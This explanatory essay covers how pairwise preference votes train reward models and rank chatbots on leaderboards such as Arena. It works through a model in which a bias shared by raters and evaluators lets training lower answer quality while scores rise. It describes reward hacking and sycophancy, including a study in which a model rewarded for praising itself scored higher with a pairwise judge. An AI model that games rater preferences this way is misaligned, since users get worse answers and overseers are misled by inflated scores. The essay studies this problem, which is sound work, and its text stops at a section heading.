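# Shared blind spots when pairwise preferences both train and evaluate language models

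## How pairwise comparisons are used to train and to rank language models

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to train models to produce more answers of the kind people pick. They also rank finished models by how often each one's answers are preferred. Comparisons are appealing because almost anyone can read two cover letters and choose the better one, even though nobody can write down a complete standard for a good cover letter.

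People may choose an answer partly for its length, formatting or confident tone. If they do so both when they supply training data and when they vote on finished models, training can teach a model to exploit these preferences, and the model's higher rank can then be mistaken for progress. This is an example of a shared blind spot, an error in judging quality that is present in both the training signal and the evaluation, so that the evaluation cannot reveal it.

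The same vote can be used to train a language model and to rank language models, so an error in the vote could affect both. Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises and gets two correct answers. Answer A runs to 400 words under bold headings, and Answer B explains yeast and carbon dioxide in 60 words. The person picks A. The record of this vote contains the prompt, the two texts, the names of the two models that wrote them, and the choice. Training requires the prompt, the texts and the choice, while ranking requires only the names and the choice, but both use the same formula.

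### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one score, s, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A should win about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero.

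Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats a third competitor C 69% of the time, then under the model, A must beat C 83% of the time. Actual preferences may not follow this pattern, since people can prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another, and a single score per competitor can't represent both reasons.

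### From a vote to a trained model

In training, the competitors are answers. A reward model is a model, usually itself a language model with a modified output, that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). Its developer fits it by putting these numbers where the scores stood in the Bradley-Terry formula. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, the loss on one comparison is:

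loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives the long answer about bread a score of 1.2 and the short one 0.4. It then assigns a probability of 0.69 to the person's choice, the long answer, and the loss is 0.37. If the person had picked the short answer, the loss would have been 1.17, and the correction to the model would have been more than twice as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, these corrections produce a function that can score answers nobody has judged. Because the label records only which answer won, anything in the text that helps predict the winner can raise the score, whether it is the chemistry or the headings.

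Developers have several ways of passing this signal on to the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a distribution over answers to each prompt. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with new answers. In its usual form the procedure maximizes

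average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the reference is the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy would be free to drift toward strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the extra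 term cancels. What is left goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference. Minimizing the loss raises the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's above its value under the reference. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes the long bread answer three times as likely as the reference does, and the short one a third as likely, the implied reward gap is only 0.22, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 55% for the long answer. A consistent preference in the data would therefore keep pushing the policy further.

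Best-of-N selection is simpler and doesn't require changing the language model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. When N is 16, the reward model would rank the chosen answer, on average, at around the 94th percentile of all the answers the language model might have written. Developers can show that answer to the user or train the language model on many answers chosen this way.

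Pairwise comparisons have also been used for years to rank the trained models, not only individual answers. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), as one of the two leading open models in a ranking built from 130,000 user votes.

### From votes to a leaderboard

That ranking was an early version of Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. It began as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, named first LMArena and then Arena. According to its May 2023 launch post, Arena relied on votes because open-ended questions are very hard to grade with a program, so someone has to read the answers.

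On the Chatbot Arena website, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, declare both bad, or keep chatting until they prefer one model. There is no rubric. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because a common grading standard would be hard to set for so many different users. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast after that point do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Filters also remove conversations containing a model or company name.

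The calculation is a logistic regression, which *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes step by step. Each vote becomes a row with one column per model, containing +1 for the left-hand model, −1 for the right-hand model and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds one coefficient per model so that the sigmoid of the difference between the two models' coefficients best predicts the outcomes. It uses the same cross-entropy loss that fits a reward model. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

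Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, and so suits players who improve. Most language models stay fixed once released, so LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit over the whole history of votes, where the order of the votes does not matter. This made the ratings more stable and the confidence intervals more informative. The fit also reweights the votes because the site does not pair all models equally often.

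The published numbers still look like chess ratings. Arena's launch post used a logistic curve with base 10, so for two Arena scores R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The score s used above can be converted to this scale by dividing it by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303), multiplying by 400 and adding a constant. Arena calls the multiplication and the constant purely cosmetic. The gap of 0.8 between the two bread answers would be 139 points.

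Gaps between leading models are far smaller. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 1,527 points. The formula turns its lead over some other models into these expected win rates, with ties counted as half:

| Opponent | Score | Gap | Expected win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
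| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

The first-place model would thus be expected to win about 55 of every 100 votes against the fifteenth-place model. Even a mild preference among voters for some surface feature, meaning a property of presentation such as length or tone, could reorder the top of such a list.

The way votes are collected can bias them. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started to count the votes from them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in the new data: voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression so that the biases would no longer distort the models' coefficients. Style control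 uses the same method to adjust for length and formatting.

The site has grown a great deal since it was a student project. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video and code, had collected more than 82 million votes. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that paid evaluations bring in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

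### One answer or a whole model

The two uses share a formula, but a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, while a leaderboard scores a model across all its users' prompts. The reward model's loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so training does not make a score of 3 on a poem comparable with a score of 3 on a tax question. An Arena score is a kind of average over whatever mix of prompts users submit. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analyzed, 77% of conversations were in English and conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the scores were weighted heavily toward short exchanges in English.

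A bias therefore affects training and ranking differently. If raters prefer long answers, a reward model can favor the longer answer on every prompt, so the policy can earn more reward each time by writing more. On the leaderboard, the same preference affects the ranking only if models differ in typical length. If all the models were equally wordy, the preference would have little effect on their scores, even though training on it had made every model wordier.

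### What training and evaluation can have in common

Training and evaluation may share only the pairwise format, or they may also share the kind of rater, or even the pool of votes.

Comparisons used for training and for ranking may have only their format in common. Anthropic's HH dataset, an early public collection of comparisons for training, came from 143 people writing in one language, and its answers averaged 79 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). By January 2024, Arena had votes from 90,051 users in 149 languages, on answers that averaged 269 tokens. If a model were trained on HH and ranked on Arena, different people would supply the comparisons at each stage, and they would ask different questions. The two groups of raters could still make the same mistakes, because both chose between two texts shown side by side and neither had to verify the texts' claims.

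Crowd leaderboards and preference training both use pairwise comparisons. When the training comparisons come from ordinary people reading chatbot answers, they also use the same kind of rater. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's crowd agrees well with expert raters, which is good evidence that the votes carry information about quality. It is weaker evidence against a shared taste, since experts and amateurs could agree on most pairs while both favoring longer answers.

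Training and evaluation can share a machine rater when a benchmark uses an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval used GPT-4 to approximate human judgment, as did some training sets, including UltraFeedback. A model trained on GPT-4's judgments and then tested on AlpacaEval is therefore judged by the same rater in both stages. The overlap was smaller for Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which was trained on UltraFeedback's comparisons but ranked by people on Arena. When people supply the training comparisons and a model judges the benchmark, training and evaluation still share the pairwise format, but they share the kind of rater only to the extent that the judge has picked up human tastes.

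Training and evaluation are most closely connected when a developer trains a reward model on the leaderboard's own votes. LMArena released the software behind its rankings with an example that fits a leaderboard to a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, using only the two model names and the winner. Anyone can fit a reward model to the same votes by using the texts and the winner instead. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since 30 April 2026, companies that test unreleased models on the site also receive conversation data privately to help improve them. The connection remains even when different votes train and rank a model, as long as the same population of visitors, with the same sorts of prompts, supplies both. Holding out some votes for evaluation guards against memorized examples, but the people who cast those votes have the same tastes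 as the rest.

Not all training depends on comparisons, however. Many models now learn partly from checkable rewards, for which a program runs code against tests, compares a numerical result with the known answer, or verifies a formal proof line by line, so a wrong proof can't pass just because it reads well. Arena has moved some way in this direction. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, has used signals such as retries and user corrections alongside votes. The problem of shared blind spots therefore mostly concerns open-ended answers, such as advice, explanation, criticism, summaries and conversation. It can also affect mathematics and code, because a model that learned to solve equations from an answer key may still have learned from people's preferences how to present the solution and how sure of it to sound.

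## Why an error shared by training and evaluation does not show up in the score

A model with only two numbers per answer is enough to show how training can make answers worse while their measured score goes up. Let q be the quality of an answer and s the amount of some surface feature in it, such as length or expressed confidence. Raters choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, but the value they act on is

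u = q + w·s

The weight w measures how strongly the feature influences raters. At w = 0, they judge quality alone, and at w = 1, an extra unit of the feature adds as many votes as an extra unit of quality. The votes depend only on u, so neither a reward model nor a leaderboard has separate information about q.

### How training moves quality and the feature

Suppose a reward model learns u exactly. Before training, the language model's answers to a prompt vary in quality and in the feature. Let the two follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with both means set to zero, standard deviations σ_q and σ_s, and correlation ρ.

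The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, which is also the starting point of DPO, reweights the reference model's answers by e^(r/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves briefly that no other policy does as well. For any policy, the objective equals a constant minus a multiple of that policy's KL divergence from the maximizing policy, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical.

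Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function gives another Gaussian. The spread and the correlation stay the same and only the averages move. With a = (1, w) for the weights and Σ for the covariance matrix of q and s, completing the square gives

shift in the averages = Σa/β

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same Gaussian formula in a proof about what audits of a reward model can certify. Written out for the two features, it becomes

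change in q = σ_q(σ_q + wρσ_s)/β

change in s = σ_s(wσ_s + ρσ_q)/β

change in u = (variance of u)/β

A variance is never negative, so training never lowers the average of u. If the evaluators weigh the feature as the raters did, the trained model always scores at least as well as the model it started from. Its quality can still fall. In the formula for q, the first term in the brackets comes from rewarding quality and the second from rewarding the feature. The second term is negative when answers with more of the feature tend to be worse. Quality falls when this term outweighs the first, making σ_q + wρσ_s negative.

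### A worked case

Take σ_q = 1, σ_s = 2, ρ = −0.6, w = 1 and β = 2. The feature varies twice as much as quality, raters give the two equal weight, and answers with more of the feature tend to be worse. This could describe a model that pads its answers when it has little to say. The changes are then

change in q = 1 × (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1

change in s = 2 × (2 − 0.6)/2 = +1.4

change in u = −0.1 + 1.4 = +1.3

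With a lead of 1.3 log-odds, a typical answer from the trained model beats a typical answer from the original about 79% of the time. Because individual answers vary, the trained model wins only about 68% of randomly drawn pairs. That win rate corresponds to a lead of roughly 130 points on Arena's scale, even though the model's answers have become slightly worse.

The same formulas give the result of training on quality alone if we set w to zero in the reward and leave the voters unchanged.

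| Reward used in training | Change in quality | Change in feature | Change in measured preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Raters' choices | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The developer who rewarded quality would have a better model with a slightly lower score than before. In a direct contest, typical answers from the model trained on raters' choices would beat typical answers from the better model about 80% of the time. The figure −0.1 appears twice because a covariance matrix is symmetric, so the change in quality from training on votes always equals the change in votes from training on quality. In this statistical model, training on votes therefore lowers quality exactly when training on quality would lose votes.

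### How unbiased an evaluator has to be

Now let the evaluators have their own weight on the feature, w_e. The change they measure is

−0.1 + 1.4·w_e

which is negative only if w_e is below 1/14, or about 0.07. Evaluators with half the raters' bias would still measure a gain of 0.6 log-odds, a win rate of 65%. Evaluators with a tenth of it would measure a gain of 0.04, which is close to a tie. Using a somewhat less biased panel or judge therefore doesn't solve the problem here, since it shrinks the apparent gain without revealing the loss. Gentler training doesn't help either. A larger β makes both shifts smaller in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 1/14.

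Evaluators with no bias would prefer the trained model's typical answer 47.5% of the time. Even then, it would take about 1,600 votes to put that result two standard errors below an even split.

An experiment with an artificial bias produced a similar pattern with one set of training data but not with another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on grades from an LLM judge. In some runs they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer praised itself. After training on instruction-following tasks, the model that had received the bonus scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues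 hypothesize that the pairwise judge also favored self-praise. When they used the same bonus with medical questions, the self-praising model did worse on both the medical test and Arena-Hard. Because the two-point difference on Arena-Hard changed sign with the training data, it is weak evidence about that judge, but the instruction-following result does show that a pairwise score and a test of the task can move in opposite directions.

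### What the example assumes

The numbers above are illustrative, not measurements from a real system. The result depends most on the correlation of −0.6. With the other values fixed, quality falls only if ρ is below −0.5, so the feature has to be a fairly strong sign of a bad answer. At ρ = 0, quality rises by 0.5, just as it would under training on quality alone, while measured preference rises by 2.5. At ρ = +0.6, quality rises by 1.1 and measured preference by 3.7. Rewarding the feature then also raises quality, because the two are positively correlated. The score exaggerates the improvement but still moves in the same direction as quality. A positive correlation may well be common, since a longer answer often has more in it. A bias in the votes therefore doesn't by itself imply that training on them makes a model worse.

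The example also assumes that value is a linear function of q and s, that one covariance matrix fits every prompt, that the reward model has learned the raters' values without error, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It further assumes that all raters share the same w and that evaluators see the same kinds of prompts as those used in training. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

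The guarantee that the preference score doesn't fall holds for any distribution of answers, so it doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. The starting model is one of the policies training could choose, and its KL penalty is zero. The best policy must do at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its average reward must be at least as high. If the evaluators use the same values as the reward, they will measure any increase.

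For quality or any other property of an answer, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general version of the shift. In the notation used here, the average of a property g changes by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Whatever is overrepresented among highly rewarded answers becomes more common, whether or not it caused the high reward. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of starting answers that have it. Training of this kind therefore has little effect on habits that the starting model almost never or almost always shows.

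Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for best-of-N selection, which uses the reward's rank instead of its exponential. In the worked example, keeping the best of 16 answers would lower quality by 0.22 and raise the feature by 3.07. Both changes are larger than before, but their ratio and the evaluator's threshold are the same.

The Gaussian case does simplify the role of β, which changes the size of each shift but never its direction. With other distributions, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate as training optimizes the reward more strongly, and a property that had been declining can start to increase. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a more severe failure, in which the errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. The KL penalty does not prevent the damage in that case.

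### What one score per item leaves out

A model that improved its quality by 1.3 and did not change the feature would have the same score, and the same expected win rate against every opponent, as the model in the worked case, whose quality fell. More votes would make both scores more precise without separating them. The Bradley-Terry formula would fit the votes perfectly because every voter in the example follows it, so a good fit is not evidence that voters are judging quality.

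Reward models have the same limitation on a smaller scale. Two answers to the same prompt can each get a reward of 3 for different mixtures of substance and presentation, and training will reinforce both equally.

Actual votes don't follow the formula perfectly, and the departures show something about how people compare answers. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used Arena's votes to test the rule that the results of A against B and of B against C determine the result of A against C. They had reason to expect the rule to fail for similar models, based on an example that the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1960. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners who compare them will choose the slightly better one quite consistently. Choosing between either recording and something of a different kind is more a matter of taste.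 The better recording therefore wins the direct comparison more often than the two recordings' results against other things would suggest.

Language models come in families of near-copies, such as two dated versions of one model. To measure whether votes between relatives were more lopsided than their scores implied, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k(s_A − s_B)

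Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and k is 1 for unrelated models. The main dataset had 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. With ties left out, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. In one of the larger samples, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

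The effect is fairly secure for this period, but its size is less certain. The effect persisted when the researchers separated coding prompts from other prompts, gave every model a new score each week, or dropped the weeks after a model's launch. The figure for versions rests on only 17 pairs of models and has a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. It falls to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win, as it does on Arena. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24 for versions, with an interval that includes no effect. Related models also tied more often, in 43% to 44% of votes for versions and sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters seem either to find near-copies indistinguishable or to prefer one rather firmly.

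Surface similarity between two models' answers was a good predictor of how decisive the votes between them were. In the 2025 data, similar wording was the best predictor, and family relations between the models added almost no information beyond it. In the 2024 data with answer texts, similar formatting was the best predictor, especially the use of lists, though family relations still added information. In both years, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did.

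The two-feature model offers one explanation. Suppose voters differ in w, so some like long answers and others dislike them. Two versions of one model write answers of about the same length, so voters choose by quality, and even a small advantage in quality wins consistently. When the opponent's answers are much longer, some voters favor them for their length and others count it against them, which moves the result toward an even split. Bakshi and colleagues could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that individual voters find similar answers easier to compare. Their similarity results are also correlations, because a shared training history makes answers alike in many ways at once.

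Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard. The corrected order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, no model moved by more than 8 points, and no two siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between relatives had little influence on the overall fit. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On held-out votes, the uncorrected scores made the odds between relatives about 9% too close to even. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two siblings to within 3 percentage points, while estimates from the siblings' votes against other models stayed about 2.5 percentage points off however many votes were used.

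Arena's users see only two answers at a time, so their votes cannot test Luce's choice axiom, the stronger claim that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with four LLM judges, which chose among two or three answers to 200 prompts. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the first two instead of an unrelated answer, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The log-odds of the other answer over that one rose by 0.10. Within individual prompts, however, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from similar answers doing well or badly on the same prompts.

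It is unknown whether any of this carries over to reward models. Training often compares two answers sampled from the same policy, which are even more closely related than answers from two versions of a model. If votes between such answers are unusually decisive, a reward model or DPO with a single scale for all comparisons would misestimate the gaps between them. Bakshi and colleagues propose this only as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores single answers and not whole models. They tried to test it on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and called the result inconclusive. The multiplier for two summaries from one policy was 1.17 in the full data but 1.02 in the part meant for training reward models. Comparisons between more similar summaries were also less decisive, the reverse of the pattern on Arena.

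### Raters who disagree

All raters in the worked case had the same taste. When tastes differ, fitting one score also means choosing whose preferences count, and the formula determines that choice even if nobody states it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Its example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs the information.

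Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when the answer includes the grant information, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including it has an average effect of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so users as a group are better off with it. But each comparison records only which answer a user preferred, not how much it mattered to them. If everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the answer with the information wins only 20% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit then puts it 1.39 log-odds below the other answer, and training will teach the chatbot to leave the grants out.

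Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if all pairs of answers come up equally often and there are enough votes, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others in the pool. Unlike ranking answers by how much good they do on average, this tends to give little weight to very strong preferences. That may be an advantage when an extreme minority wants something dangerous, but it does harm in the college example.

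Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. If people's deviations from the average opinion follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and are independent between answers, the fitted order matches the order by average value. Differences in taste for a surface feature generally break this condition, because all answers with the feature gain or lose together. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only which answer won can always recover the order by average value, even from unlimited comparisons.

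The researchers found a real case in Anthropic's HH dataset, where raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves together isn't told which standard applied. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half alone did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters disagree. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This method can help when raters disagree, but in the two-feature example everyone shares the same bias, so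 there would be no disagreement to detect.

A leaderboard averages over its voters in the same way. If the voters on Arena resembled the college chatbot's users, a model that left out the grants would win 80% of its votes on that question, so the omission it learned in training would raise its score. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) examined a related failure, in which a sizable group of users prefers some model ranked outside the top k to those ranked within it. Their stability standard limits any such group to a share of users on the order of 1/k. Using LMArena's data, they found that Bradley-Terry rankings can violate this standard, and they designed a ranking method that meets it.

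It is harder to establish how far individual voters depart from Arena's overall ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active users in an early Arena dataset and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of the users were below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the aggregate ranking is actively misleading for choosing a model.

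That conclusion is stronger than the data can support. The users asked an average of 59 questions each and the dataset covered about 20 models, so if each question led to one vote, a user judged each model around six times. Six votes leave a standard error of at least 140 points on a model's Arena score, even if its opponents' scores are known exactly. With so few votes, users' personal rankings would be scrambled even if they all agreed perfectly with the aggregate. The choice of formula also made a large difference. When the researchers used Elo ratings to rank the models from the same users' votes, the average correlation was 0.43. A user's taste doesn't depend on the formula, so much of the gap between the two figures must come from how each formula handles sparse data.

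There is some evidence that the differences between users are not all noise. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted that user's personal Elo ratings with 35% less error than a guess based on the average user, and Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less error. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the predictor's design based on its results on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users.

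Gârbacea and colleagues recommend separate rankings for different types of users, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. Separate rankings would help where tastes differ, and they could have revealed the low-income students' need for grant information. But they would not correct for a taste that all the groups share. If every user gives the surface feature the same weight as in the worked case, every personal ranking will show the same 1.3 log-odds gain for the model that got worse.

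## Which surface features human raters reward

In the worked case, raters gave a weight of 1 to an unnamed surface feature. The weight people give to real features, such as length, headings or a confident tone, is hard to measure because answers that differ in presentation usually differ in content too. Counting how often a feature appears in winning and losing answers therefore can't separate the effects of presentation and content. A good test changes only the presentation, or uses answers whose errors are already known.

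### When a preference for presentation is an error

The main objection to calling a preference for length and structure a bias is that both often help readers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people tend to rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones. Some prompts also ask for detail, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Similarly, a numbered recipe is easier to cook from than one written as a paragraph. A rater who picks the longer or better organized answer for such reasons has judged quality correctly.

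In the two-feature model, quality, q, includes any help that a heading gives the reader, and w·s covers only the heading's remaining appeal. A preference for a feature is therefore an error only if raters still show it when the answers are equally useful. Usefulness also depends on the answer's purpose, since an emoji may improve a birthday message but add nothing to an answer about tax.

Raters can also use a surface feature as a clue to quality. Someone who can't check the chemistry of bread dough may reasonably guess that the longer explanation is better if longer explanations usually have been. That guess may be right on average for today's answers, but rewarding it may still be a mistake, because length stops being a useful clue once the policy learns to write more without adding anything.

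Factual accuracy is a clearer test than overall preference. Finding false statements isn't a matter of taste, so a rater who misses more of them because of a confident tone has made a mistake.

### Length

The answers that human raters prefer tend to be longer. In 49,865 Arena votes analyzed in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest length difference in human preference data, and concluded that length, sentiment and politeness each have only limited influence on their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had people rate answers from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. That pattern could come from raters who want information and dislike padding, or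 from raters who like length for its own sake and notice only obvious repetition.

Some evidence from medicine weakens the case for treating length as a sign of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases with scores on a list of grading criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but higher Bradley-Terry preference was correlated with lower scores on the safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, and safety is only part of what makes a medical answer useful.

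In *Style over Substance* (2023; COLING 2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Preferring an answer with errors to one that is too short can be reasonable, because the short answer may omit what the user needs, while a small factual error may do little harm. Preferring it to an ungrammatical answer is harder to excuse, because a reader can usually work out what a clumsy sentence means but can't recover the truth from a false one. One likely reason for both results is that anyone can see brevity and bad grammar at a glance, whereas finding a false statement takes knowledge or research.

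*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct human experiment on length. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks under instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 practicing lawyers picked the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The answers meant to be better were usually also longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which one was longer and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 matched pairs.

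The researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of other differences stay the same. Under these assumptions, length was associated with about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance, about twice the share from everything else that made them better. The answer meant to be worse should therefore win slightly more than half the time when it is longer.

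Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as a pure length bias, since good legal work often depends on edge cases and details that take more words to cover. Regenerating an answer also changes more than its length, and a longer "intermediate" answer may contain more that a client could use. The experiment shows that experts tend to choose longer answers even when length is no longer correlated with intended quality. It doesn't show that the lawyers were wrong, because it didn't measure how useful the longer answers were.

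### Formatting

The human evidence on formatting is mostly counts. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the preferred and rejected answers in their Arena votes contained each feature. The last column divides the figure for preferred answers by the figure for rejected ones.

| Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 1.68 |
| List | 38.84% | 31.67% | 1.23 |
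| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.18 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% | 15.77% | 1.17 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 7.30% | 6.45% | 1.13 |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people prefer bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but not emoji or links. The conclusion about emoji is doubtful. Emoji were rare, appearing in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, but the gap is proportionally as large as the one for exclamation marks. The percentages correspond to about 364 preferred and 309 rejected answers, a difference of roughly two standard errors. The votes are therefore only weak evidence of a preference for emoji, but they can't rule one out.

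The ratio of 1.68 for bold text doesn't isolate the effect of bold text on votes, because the models that use more bold text may also give better answers. Longer answers have more room for lists, so part of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length. Style control separates some of these influences statistically.

Zhang and colleagues built the material for a controlled test. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it, removed it and left everything else unchanged. But language models judged these pairs, so the results don't show what people prefer. If people judged the same pairs, their choices would directly measure how much formatting appeals to them. Telling whether that preference was a mistake would take a further test, such as measuring how quickly readers find a fact in each version.

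### Assertiveness and missed errors

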